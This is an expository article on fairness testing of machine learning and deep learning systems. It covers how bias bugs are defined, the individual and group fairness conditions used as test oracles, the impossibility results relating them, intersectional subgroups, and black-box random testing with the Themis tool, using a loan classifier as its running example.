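# Fairness testing of deep learning systems: how bias bugs are defined, detected and told apart from accuracy faults

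## Bias as a software fault and the parts of a fairness test

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing in which a tester runs a program on chosen inputs to find behaviour that breaks a stated fairness condition. These programs make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Software engineers treat a breach, like a crash or a wrong total, as a sign of a fault in the system, and they call the fault a fairness bug or bias bug.

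Fairness testing research often studies credit decisions, so a loan classifier makes a good running example. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted 33 papers that work with predictions of credit risk in their survey *Fairness Testing*, whose later version covers 100 papers up to 2023. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in a paper also called *Fairness Testing*, described a hypothetical bank program that takes an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount, and returns "give loan" or "do not give loan". The example here adds the applicant's sex to those inputs and uses a neural network to make the decision.

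A neural network is in effect a long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit (or "neuron") in the first layer takes the applicant's details as numbers, computes a weighted sum of them and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on, until a last unit produces a score between 0 and 1. The bank might lend if the score is above 0.5. A deep network has several such layers. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them over many passes through old loan files, until the scores match the answers in the files as closely as it can get them.

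Those files are the training data, and the recorded answer in each file is its ground-truth label. The label might be "repaid" or "defaulted", or whatever a loan officer decided at the time. Accuracy is the share of predictions that agree with the labels, usually measured on files kept out of training. Despite its name, a ground-truth label can record a biased decision. If past officers turned down creditworthy women, their refusals are now the labels, and a network can achieve high accuracy by repeating them. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in American hospitals, where a widely used program for finding patients in need of extra care used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. As a result, it underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick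 white patients.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which a decision should not depend. If a classifier's decisions do depend on one, its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches from one answer to the other, changes with that attribute. In the simplest case, loan applicants differ only in income and sex, and the boundary for each sex is a single income. Suppose the network lends 10,000 dollars to a man with an income of 30,000 or more, but to an otherwise identical woman only from 32,000. The applicant's sex then changes the decision at an income of 31,000, but not at 15,000 or 50,000. When other features vary too, the two thresholds become two surfaces, and the affected applicants lie in the gap between them. The gap may be thin, and testing applicants at random can easily miss it, which is one reason so much of the research is about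 how to search for these cases.

### When a difference in treatment is a bug

Chen and colleagues take the standard engineering definition of a bug from an IEEE classification of software anomalies, where it means an imperfection in a program that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) had already extended this definition to machine learning, where the imperfection may be in the data as well as in the code. Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as an imperfection in a software system that causes a mismatch between its actual and required fairness conditions, and fairness testing as any activity that reveals such bugs by executing code. This definition excludes reading the source code and proving theorems about it, even when the aim is to find the same faults.

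Strictly, the bug is an imperfection in the system, and the tester observes only the system's behaviour. The refusal of the woman at 31,000 is a symptom, and the imperfection behind it might be a skewed set of loan files or a careless step in preparing them. Many researchers, however, call the unequal pair of decisions itself the fairness bug.

The word "required" matters more, because a difference in treatment is a bias bug only if it violates a stated fairness condition. Classifiers are meant to treat inputs differently. Galhotra and colleagues say that discrimination, as they define it, is not necessarily bad, since software that identifies pictures of cats should discriminate between cats and dogs.

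A small hiring program shows how much the choice of condition can change the result. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes the program from earlier work on program verification. Each applicant has a college rank (lower is better) and some years of experience. The program hires anyone whose rank is 5 or lower, or whose years of experience minus rank exceed −5. It never reads ethnicity, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank. An applicant with rank 17 and 13 years of experience is hired, because 13 − 17 = −4. If the same applicant belonged to the group whose rank is raised, the rank would be 22 and the difference −9, so the program would reject them.

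Akash and colleagues simulated 30,000 applicants, changed each applicant's ethnicity, adjusted their rank to match, and found that the outcome flipped for 2,250 of them (7.5%). If they had changed ethnicity but held rank fixed, they would have found no flips in the same code, because its decision rule doesn't take ethnicity as an input.

In the best-known public dispute over a biased program, the two sides also used different fairness conditions, so they could both be correct. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, violated equality of error rates because it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that it satisfied accuracy equality and predictive parity, meaning roughly that its predictions were right equally often for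 both groups, overall and among the people it flagged.

A condition also has to be precise enough to test. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Nobody can check that. It leaves open whether "fairly" refers to approval rates or to errors, and "financial background" might take in income, job history or address, any of which can act as a proxy for a protected attribute. Their own list of what a usable requirement must settle has four items:

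- the people it protects
- the protected attributes that should not separate them in this context
- the attributes whose use is justified even if it leads to unequal results (a driving test may turn away blind applicants)
- the notion of fairness that applies

Under this definition of bias, a vendor can always write down a condition that its product already meets. IBM's AIF360 toolkit alone offers more than 70 fairness measures, and many of them cannot hold at the same time. The law sometimes limits the choice. Lenders in the United States must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a fairness checker for deep learning code, also cites the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act and the EU's AI Act. Where no law or written requirement settles the matter, which Chen and colleagues note is common, the tester picks a condition and the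 finding is conditional: the classifier is at fault if the bank owes its applicants that form of fairness.

### A test from start to finish

Say the bank settles on this condition: changing an applicant's sex, and nothing else, must never change the decision.

The tester next needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an observed output passes or fails. An ordinary oracle compares one output with a known right answer, but for a loan application the right answer is usually unknown. Individual fairness can be tested without it. The tester submits the application and its counterpart (the same application with the sex changed) to the system, and records a failure if the two decisions differ. A single input can never fail on its own because, as Akash and colleagues stress, individual fairness always involves a comparison.

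If the bank had chosen a condition on groups instead, the oracle would compare the groups' loan approval rates. If 30% of applicants under 40 get a loan and 40% of those over 40 do, the gap is ten percentage points. Whether that gap counts as a failure depends on a threshold someone has to set, and Chen and colleagues describe setting it well as an unsolved problem.

The choice of condition also affects which inputs the tester can use. The bank can often use its real loan files for a group comparison, but the tester usually has to generate applicants for a paired comparison, because two real applicants who differ only in sex are hard to find. This is why nearly all the input generators in the survey are for testing individual fairness, although 46% of the papers deal with individual fairness and 46% with group fairness. Group tests also face a legal problem in Europe. EU law calls for audits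 of high-risk systems for discrimination, but Ramadan and colleagues point out that EU data-protection rules mostly forbid collecting the sensitive personal data that such an audit may need.

Then the tester runs the inputs and has to judge whether there were enough of them. Conventional testing often uses coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Line coverage reveals little about how well a neural network has been tested, because the network performs much the same arithmetic for every applicant. Researchers have proposed other measures, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. Chen and colleagues found no work on such measures for fairness testing by 2023, but *Contexts Matter* (2024), an empirical study of fairness testing for deep learning, reports strong interest in them.

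Plain random sampling at least allows a statistical answer. If 10,000 randomly drawn pairs all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pairs would fail, because at that failure rate the chance of 10,000 passes in a row is only 5% (0.9997 to the power 10,000). This holds only for the population the pairs were drawn from, and even such a low failure rate could affect many applicants at a large bank.

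At the end of the textbook process, the tester reports the failing pairs in enough detail for engineers to reproduce them. The engineers look for the cause, repair the system and rerun the tests, and someone monitors the live decisions after release. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people on four AI projects at a large South American software company and found that fairness checking was mostly ad hoc and iterative, with too little time and few suitable tools. One company is a narrow sample, but nothing in the research literature suggests that this one is unusually careless.

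### The parts of a system that a tester can examine

The loan decision depends on more than the network. Chen and colleagues divide a machine learning system into five parts and examine the fairness testing done on each.

The training data is one component that can be tested for bias. Usually data serves as the input for testing a program, but here the data is under test and the "test input" is a program that checks it, for instance for features that reveal a protected attribute. In 2016 Amazon turned out to be leaving many minority neighbourhoods out of its free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it used postal codes, which correlated strongly with race.

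The training program, which prepares the data and fits the network, can introduce bias through choices that look purely technical, such as how it fills in missing values or compresses the network. Sara Hooker and colleagues found that two standard compression methods, deleting weights and storing them less precisely, can amplify gender bias in a classifier of hair colour.

Most fairness testing examines the trained model through its inputs and outputs, and sometimes its internal workings. Chen and colleagues knew of no fairness testing for the framework, the library that supplies the learning algorithms (such as TensorFlow or PyTorch), or for the surrounding software, such as data storage and user interfaces.

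The gap matters because faults can arise from how components interact. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one component computes a money-laundering risk score from nationality and place of birth, as regulations allow, and passes it to a second component that sets credit lines. The credit model never receives nationality, but its decisions may still depend on it through the risk score. A tester who varies only the credit model's inputs may miss this dependence. *Contexts Matter* criticizes model test generators more generally for commonly assuming that the rest of the system stays fixed.

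Since 2023 the gap has narrowed slightly for the surrounding software. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) tested systems in which a language model answers using passages fetched from a database. They examined the fetching component separately and measured how far its results shifted when a query mentioned, for example, a person's race. This is only a partial counterexample, because the fetching component relies on its own learned model. De Souza Santos and colleagues also found designers who check user interfaces for bias, but this was a workplace practice, not a published method.

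The gap seems to remain for frameworks. The nearest evidence is about hardware, a layer further down. *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that when the hardware changed in a facial recognition task, accuracy stayed fairly stable for majority groups but varied considerably for minority groups. The paper studies an effect rather than testing for bugs, but its result makes it hard to assume that the layers beneath the model are neutral.

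The wider research on software fairness is similarly uneven. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) sorted 95 studies by the stage of development they address, counting some under more than one. They found 46 studies on implementation and 38 on testing, but only 7 on planning, 7 on deployment and 9 on maintenance.

### From FairTest to deep networks

Psychometricians were examining the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, and software engineers took up the subject of fairness around 2008. FairTest, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, was an early tool that treated unfairness as something to debug. It looks for statistically significant associations between a program's outputs and its users' protected attributes, and treats each one as a fairness bug. It needs a set of inputs to work from.

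Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues published in 2017, needs only a description of valid inputs. It generates the inputs itself, changes the protected attribute and checks whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues describe it as the first fairness testing approach for machine learning software to come from software engineering.

The field then grew quickly and shifted its focus to deep learning. Of the papers in the survey, 89% date from 2019 or later, and from that year work on deep learning overtook work on machine learning in general. This happened partly because companies were adopting deep networks and partly because these networks are harder to reason about directly. An engineer who suspects the hiring program above can read its few lines, see that college rank drives the decision, and ask where college rank comes from. The code of a loan network specifies only its layers and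 how to train it. The rule that treats the woman at 31,000 differently from her male counterpart is spread over thousands of weights, none of which means much alone, so the engineer has to run the network to find the pair.

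## The fairness conditions a model is tested against

A model can be tested against many fairness conditions. Researchers call a condition individual if it compares people with one another, as a tester does when looking for pairs like the one at 31,000 dollars. A group condition compares rates, such as the approval rates of men and women in the bank's loan files. The same network can pass one kind of condition and fail the other.

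Both can be written with a few symbols. A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on the application, and Ŷ is the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). Y is the ground-truth label, 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability of a loan for applicants whose protected attribute has the value a.

### Comparing one person with another

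The simplest individual condition, fairness through unawareness, restricts what the program may read. The decision has to be a function of the other features alone:

Ŷ = f(X)

Two applicants with the same X then get the same decision, whatever their sex. Checking this requires no ground-truth labels, and a bank can comply by deleting the sex field. But other fields may still reveal an applicant's sex, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the approach ineffective for this reason.

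The condition behind Themis lets the program read the attribute but forbids it to make any difference. A program is free of causal discrimination if, for every x and any two values a and a′,

f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

This means that changing the protected attribute alone never changes the decision, which is the condition the bank settled on earlier. The tester again needs no label. "Causal" here refers only to the program, and the tester assumes nothing about why men and women have different incomes.

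Galhotra and colleagues turn the condition into a score, the share of all possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the output. If possible incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000 dollars, the gap between 30,000 and 32,000 gives the loan network a score of 2%. If the bank's customers are spread evenly between 25,000 and 35,000, the score is 20% for them. Galhotra and colleagues call a score on such a subset apparent discrimination, and it may be the figure the bank cares about.

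A program that passes on every input behaves exactly like one that never received the attribute. The test therefore shares the weakness of unawareness and misses discrimination through proxies. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a condition that takes proxies into account:

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

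For a person with features x and attribute a, the chance of each decision y must be the same as it would have been if the attribute had been a′ and everything it causes had changed with it. The calculation has three steps: inferring the background factors U, which the attribute does not cause, from the person's recorded data; setting the attribute to its new value; and recomputing the other features and the decision. In the hiring program, this calculation changed the rank from 17 to 22.

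Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show how far these conditions can diverge. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 2, the one outside the group has a taste for red of 2 and the one inside it has a taste for red of 3.

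An insurer that bases its price only on a driver's taste for red overcharges the second driver. Its model doesn't use race, so it passes the unawareness and causal tests, but it fails counterfactual fairness. An insurer that also uses race to subtract the extra 1 charges both drivers the same. Its model is counterfactually fair but fails the causal test, because changing the race field while holding the car fixed changes the price.

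Counterfactual fairness also needs no label, but it requires a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else, which is a strong assumption. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, warn that an inaccurate causal model can lead to misleading conclusions, and constructing believable counterfactual people is itself a research problem. Researchers also dispute whether "the same person, but white" means anything definite. According to Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Judea Pearl, whose causal framework Kusner and colleagues use, allows such statements, while Hernán and Robins accept only well-defined interventions, such as changing the name on a résumé. Mitchell and colleagues add that some causal paths may be acceptable. For example, an employer might consider it fair for race to affect hiring through its effect on education.

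Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, and they make "similar" a number. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for interchangeable to 1 for entirely different. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The condition is

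D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

This is a Lipschitz condition, which means the outputs may not be further apart than the inputs. With only two outcomes, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has an 80% chance, the other's chance must be between 75% and 85%.

The condition compares probabilities, and a network with a hard cut-off gives two near neighbours on opposite sides of the decision boundary probabilities of 0 and 1. This breaks the condition unless the metric puts the two at least 1 apart. A tester can avoid this problem by applying the condition to the network's score instead of its final decision.

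This condition needs no ground-truth label, but it does need a metric, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagine a regulator imposing the metric or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and the metric would be public and open to revision. It may also have to take group membership into account. In one of their examples, the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance, so an employer who ignores culture and recruits from economics picks the wrong people from the first culture.

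Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, leave a version of this condition out of their list. The distance between people depends on the units of each feature, and they think standardizing the units "just papers over the problem". Mitchell and colleagues describe a workaround in which people judge whether particular pairs deserve similar treatment, so nobody has to write a formula for the distance. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) presents the condition as a generalization of causal discrimination. If the distance is zero between any two people who differ only in the protected attribute, the causal condition follows.

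None of the four individual fairness conditions uses labels, but a newer one, accurate fairness, needs them because it also requires the shared answer to be correct.

### Comparing rates between groups

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

It needs no label, since it ignores whether anyone repays. Hardt and colleagues proposed two conditions that do use the label. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group:

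P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a′)

Equal opportunity requires groups to have equal true positive rates, which are measured among people who would repay (Y = 1). Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are measured among people who would not repay (Y = 0).

These formulas use labels that are hard to get in lending. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a bank observes repayment only for the people it lent to. Nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid, and those are the people an equal-opportunity test is meant to protect.

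Suppose for now that the labels are known, and that 60 of 100 applicants in group G and 30 of 100 in group P are creditworthy. Four classifiers would treat them as follows.

| Classifier | Approved in G / P | Creditworthy approved, G / P | Uncreditworthy approved, G / P | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| Rejects everyone | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% |
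| Approves 45 good borrowers in G and 45 bad ones in P | 45 / 45 | 75% / 0% | 0% / 64% | 55% |
| Imperfect but even | 56 / 38 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% |

The perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but fails statistical parity by 30 percentage points. Testers often allow some slack, and a common threshold is the four-fifths rule, under which the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one:

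P(Ŷ = 1 | A = P) ≥ 0.8 × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = G)

The perfect classifier's ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. To pass while approving all 60 good borrowers in G, it would have to approve 48 people in P, 18 of whom will not repay. To pass without making a bad loan, it could approve at most 37 people in G, turning away at least 23 who would have repaid.

The rule comes from employment. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) notes that a group condition gained legal force there in 1978. A tester who applies the rule to loans is borrowing a convention from that field. Because the rule limits the ratio between approval rates, it is much stricter than a limit on their difference when approvals are rare. Rates of 2% and 1% fail it, although they are only one percentage point apart.

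Rejecting everyone satisfies all three group conditions with 55% accuracy, because it correctly refuses the 40 and 70 uncreditworthy applicants. It also satisfies the four individual conditions, since a program that always gives the same answer cannot treat two people differently. Passing results on these conditions therefore do not show whether the classifier is useful. The third classifier, which picks the wrong people in P, also passes statistical parity. Dwork and colleagues suggest that someone might do this deliberately, to build a case that lending to the group is pointless. Hardt and colleagues think it can also happen unintentionally, when the training data contain few people from that group.

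Researchers disagree about whether the perfect classifier has a bias bug. Hardt and colleagues say that predicting the actual outcome can hardly count as discrimination. Kusner and colleagues disagree in cases where the outcome results from the attribute. If prejudiced employers turn down members of P, and people without jobs default more often, then the 30 in the example partly reflects the prejudice, and a classifier that reproduces that number is not counterfactually fair. A label can also be an inaccurate measurement. In another of their examples, police record more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily, and equal opportunity computed from arrest records does not correct this. Statistical parity doesn't depend on the label, and Mitchell and colleagues list distrust of labels among the reasons for choosing it.

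### Objections to group scores, and the replies

Galhotra and colleagues designed Themis around causal discrimination because they saw two faults in group scores, which measure gaps in approval rates. In their example, a bank's program decides loans for applicants of two imaginary races, green and purple. If the program gives a loan to a green applicant and refuses an otherwise identical purple one, then does the reverse for another pair, the two cases cancel out and the group score is zero. The score is also zero if the program lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, even though it treats the two races differently.

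The causal score detects both cases. Galhotra and colleagues also prove that, over the full set of possible inputs, the group score never exceeds the causal score. If a program approves loans for 65% of inputs with race set to purple and 23% of those with race set to green, changing race alone must change the decision for at least 42% of inputs.

Defenders of group conditions can reply that the example of random approvals is a strong objection to statistical parity but a much weaker one to conditions that use labels. If savings predict repayment, a lender that chooses green applicants by savings and purple applicants at random will approve a smaller share of the purple applicants who would repay. An equal-opportunity test would show this gap.

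The theorem also depends on counting every possible input equally. Among real customers, features are correlated, and the group gap can then be larger than the causal score. Galhotra and colleagues describe a program that reads only income and savings. Its causal score for age is zero, yet it lends to older people more often because they tend to have more of both. The researchers treat this as apparent discrimination and say that it matters, citing Amazon's delivery areas.

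The strongest argument for group fairness conditions comes from the law. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. British law calls the second indirect discrimination. A causal test fits disparate treatment well. But Black and colleagues point out that neither disparate impact nor indirect discrimination requires a causal link to the protected attribute, so even a test of counterfactual fairness may miss discrimination that a court could act on. They add that a gap between groups does not prove a violation, because an employer may be able to justify it as a business necessity.

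Dwork and colleagues describe a way to abuse their own condition. Suppose nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, and the metric counts people with low scores as very different from people with high ones. A lender could then show everyone with a low score an advertisement hostile enough to drive them away. The lender would still be treating similar people alike, but would lose almost all of its minority customers and keep most of the others. Comparing rates between the groups would reveal the disparity.

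Galhotra and colleagues rightly object that bias against some members of a group can cancel out bias in favor of others, and group testers cannot easily answer this. Black and colleagues illustrate the problem with a synthetic hiring dataset, where they match each woman to a similar man and list the women whose outcome differs from their match's. If as many women do better than their match as do worse, men and women are hired at the same rate. In their data, the women who did better had much longer hair than those who did worse, so an equal rate could hide a penalty on short-haired women. More generally, Hardt and colleagues concede that two systems can produce identical statistics through mechanisms that people would judge very differently, and that no test based only on decisions, labels and group membership can tell them apart.

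The two camps mostly describe different faults. If a model has good proxies for the protected attribute, passing a causal test is only weak evidence that it is fair. Equal approval rates are likewise weak evidence that any particular applicant was treated fairly. Dwork and colleagues used the earthmover distance to work out how far the two kinds of fairness can diverge. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one group to make that group look like the other. When all distances between individuals are at most 1, it equals the largest gap in approval rates that their individual condition permits.

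In the example, say that two people are at distance 0 if they are equally creditworthy and at distance 1 otherwise. Turning group P into group G means moving 30 of its 100 members a distance of 1, so the distance between the groups is 0.3. A classifier can therefore treat similar people identically and still have a gap of 30 points, as the perfect classifier does. If the bank wants statistical parity anyway, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping the individual condition within each group and relaxing it between them. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also adopts individual conditions that let the decision rule use the protected attribute.

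### Conditions that cannot hold together

Group conditions also conflict with each other. The fourth classifier in the table, the imperfect but even one, approves 80% of creditworthy and 20% of uncreditworthy applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. In G it approves 48 good borrowers and 8 bad ones, and 86% of its loans are repaid. In P it approves 24 good and 14 bad, and only 63% are repaid. It therefore fails predictive parity, the condition Northpointe relied on, which requires approval to mean the same thing in each group:

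P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a′)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why no adjustment can fix this. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who are creditworthy. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approved people who repay, FNR (false negative rate) the share of creditworthy people the bank refuses, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of uncreditworthy people it approves. Good loans make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and bad loans make up (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of bad loans to good ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, and solving for FPR gives

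FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR unless the bank makes no bad loans. If the bank requires 86% repayment in P as well, while still approving 80% of good borrowers, it can make only 4 bad loans there. An uncreditworthy applicant would then have a 20% chance of a loan in G and about a 6% chance in P.

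Chouldechova applied the formula to ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these base rates differed, COMPAS could not satisfy predictive parity at any cut-off without producing unequal error rates. Some critics had said that ProPublica chose too low a cut-off for "high risk", but the error rates were still unequal at the higher cut-off they preferred.

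Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score
- balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group
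- balance for the negative class: the same for people who turn out negative

All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If positives have an average score of s and negatives an average score of t in both groups, then ps + (1 − p)t = p. This equation is linear in p, so it can hold for two different base rates only if s = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate fairness on all three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction.

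Mitchell and colleagues report that statistical parity and equalized odds also cannot both hold when base rates differ, unless the classifier is useless. A group's approval rate is p times the true positive rate plus (1 − p) times the false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. If equalized odds holds and p differs between groups, the approval rates can match only when the classifier approves good and bad borrowers equally often, for example by rejecting everyone.

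A model may therefore pass one test only by failing another. A test suite that requires both predictive parity and equalized odds will fail every realistic model of a population with unequal base rates, even if the code and training contain no mistakes. Kim and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries one training method after another and never learns that a regulator's constraints are impossible to meet. They show that most group conditions are simple functions of eight counts (true and false positives and negatives for each of two groups), so she could check for conflicts before training.

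The theorems do not determine which condition to give up. They also take the base rates as given. Rearrest is an imperfect record of crime, and repayment records can miss informal loans within immigrant communities, so part of a measured difference between groups may be measurement error. Kusner and colleagues argue that when the protected attribute causes the outcome, decisions should not be based on that outcome. In their view, the conflict between conditions is then irrelevant, because the bank would predict a different target that does not vary with the attribute.

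### Groups within groups

The conditions so far divide people into two groups, but discrimination can depend on a combination of attributes. Mitchell and colleagues cite legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women in the United States. The women could not establish sex discrimination because white women were not affected, or race discrimination because Black men were not affected.

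Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves 20 young women, 60 older women, 60 young men and 20 older men. Men and women both have a 40% approval rate, and so do young and older applicants. A tester who checks one attribute at a time finds no gap, yet the rate for young women is a third of the rate for young men. Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding attributes to a test never lowers the group score, so testing sex and age together will reveal any gap that either attribute shows alone, and may reveal others.

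One remedy is to test every subgroup, but the number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup can be defined by "yes", "no" or either answer on each one, which gives 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, subgroups. With twenty attributes there are about 3.5 billion. Most of these contain very few people or none, so a tester would also have to separate real gaps from chance.

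Michael Kearns and colleagues, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), studied classifiers that look fair on a few chosen groups and are unfair to subgroups within them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) writes their condition as a limit on the worst subgroup. Let C be a collection of rules that define subgroups, with c(A) = 1 for people whom rule c includes and 0 for everyone else. Then

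max over c in C of |P(Ŷ = 1 | c(A) = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | c(A) = 0)| ≤ ε

In words: for every subgroup in the collection, the approval rates inside and outside it differ by at most ε.

Kearns and colleagues showed that checking this condition is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance, without assuming that any rule fits them well. If the classifier's decisions are the labels, then a rule that picks out a subgroup with an unusual approval rate helps to predict them. A fast method for finding every such subgroup would therefore also be a fast method for weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists have shown to be hard in the worst case, even for some simple kinds of rule.

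Standard machine learning heuristics often find violations, but finding none does not prove that none exist. Kearns and colleagues use these heuristics in a training method set up as a game, in which an auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation and a learner adjusts the classifier in response. In later experiments, they found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied the conditions on single attributes but left substantial violations at the intersections of those attributes.

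## Finding discriminatory inputs without access to the network's internals

A tester could in principle determine whether a classifier is free of causal discrimination by trying every possible applicant with every value of the protected attribute. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, counted the distinct inputs that eight commonly used datasets allow. A dataset on law students allows 9.2 million, which would take about nine seconds to test at a million predictions a second. The largest, KDD, allows 4.13 quadrillion, which would take about 130 years at the same rate.

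Discriminatory inputs can be rare. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, trained six classifiers on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They estimated that changing the person's sex changes the prediction for between 0.33% and 8.84% of possible inputs, depending on the classifier. For a small neural network, the figure was 0.39%.

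The tools in this section are black-box, meaning they submit inputs and read outputs. A bank can use them on a network it bought from a vendor and cannot open, or on a model such as a random forest, which has no gradients.

### Random sampling with Themis

The user gives Themis the program, a schema of the features and their permitted values, the attributes to test, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. To measure causal discrimination, Themis then repeats four steps:

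1. Draw a random applicant, with all permitted values of each feature equally likely.
2. Run the program on the applicant and then on the counterparts, one for each other value of the protected attribute, stopping early if a decision differs.
3. Update p, the share of applicants so far whose decision changed.
4. After a minimum number of applicants, compute the margin of error and stop if it is small enough.

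The margin after r applicants is

error = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. Turned round, the formula gives the sample size: r = z² × p(1 − p) / error². Take the loan network from earlier, which treats men and women differently at 2% of possible incomes. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, Themis needs 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01², or 753 applicants. With two sexes, that means 1,506 runs of the network. One point is a coarse margin for a rate of 2%, and narrowing it to 0.2 points takes 18,824 applicants. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so four quadrillion possible inputs are no obstacle to estimating a rate.

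The stopping rule can end testing too early. If no applicant has failed by the time Themis reaches the minimum sample size, p and the computed margin are both 0, so Themis stops. If the minimum is 100 and one input in 1,000 is discriminatory, Themis has a 90% chance of stopping with a score of zero, although 100 passes in a row only rule out rates above about 3%.

Themis can also search for the sets of features against which a program discriminates by more than some threshold. Census data with 13 features have 8,191 possible sets. To shorten the search, Galhotra and colleagues use the monotonicity described earlier for group scores, where adding a feature to a set never lowers its score. Causal scores are monotonic too, because a decision that flips when sex alone changes still counts as flipped when the tester may change sex or race. Once the score for sex alone exceeds the threshold, Themis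 can skip the 4,095 larger sets that include sex.

With a threshold of 75%, this pruning cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 735 because pruning helps only when some small set already exceeds the threshold.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 classifiers trained on census records or German credit files. Eight used standard methods, and 12 used methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination by race or sex. One of the 12, a decision tree designed not to discriminate by sex, gave men and women favourable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing a person's sex flipped the tree's prediction for 11.27% of inputs. Changing race, which the tree was not designed to ignore, flipped the prediction for 38.4%.

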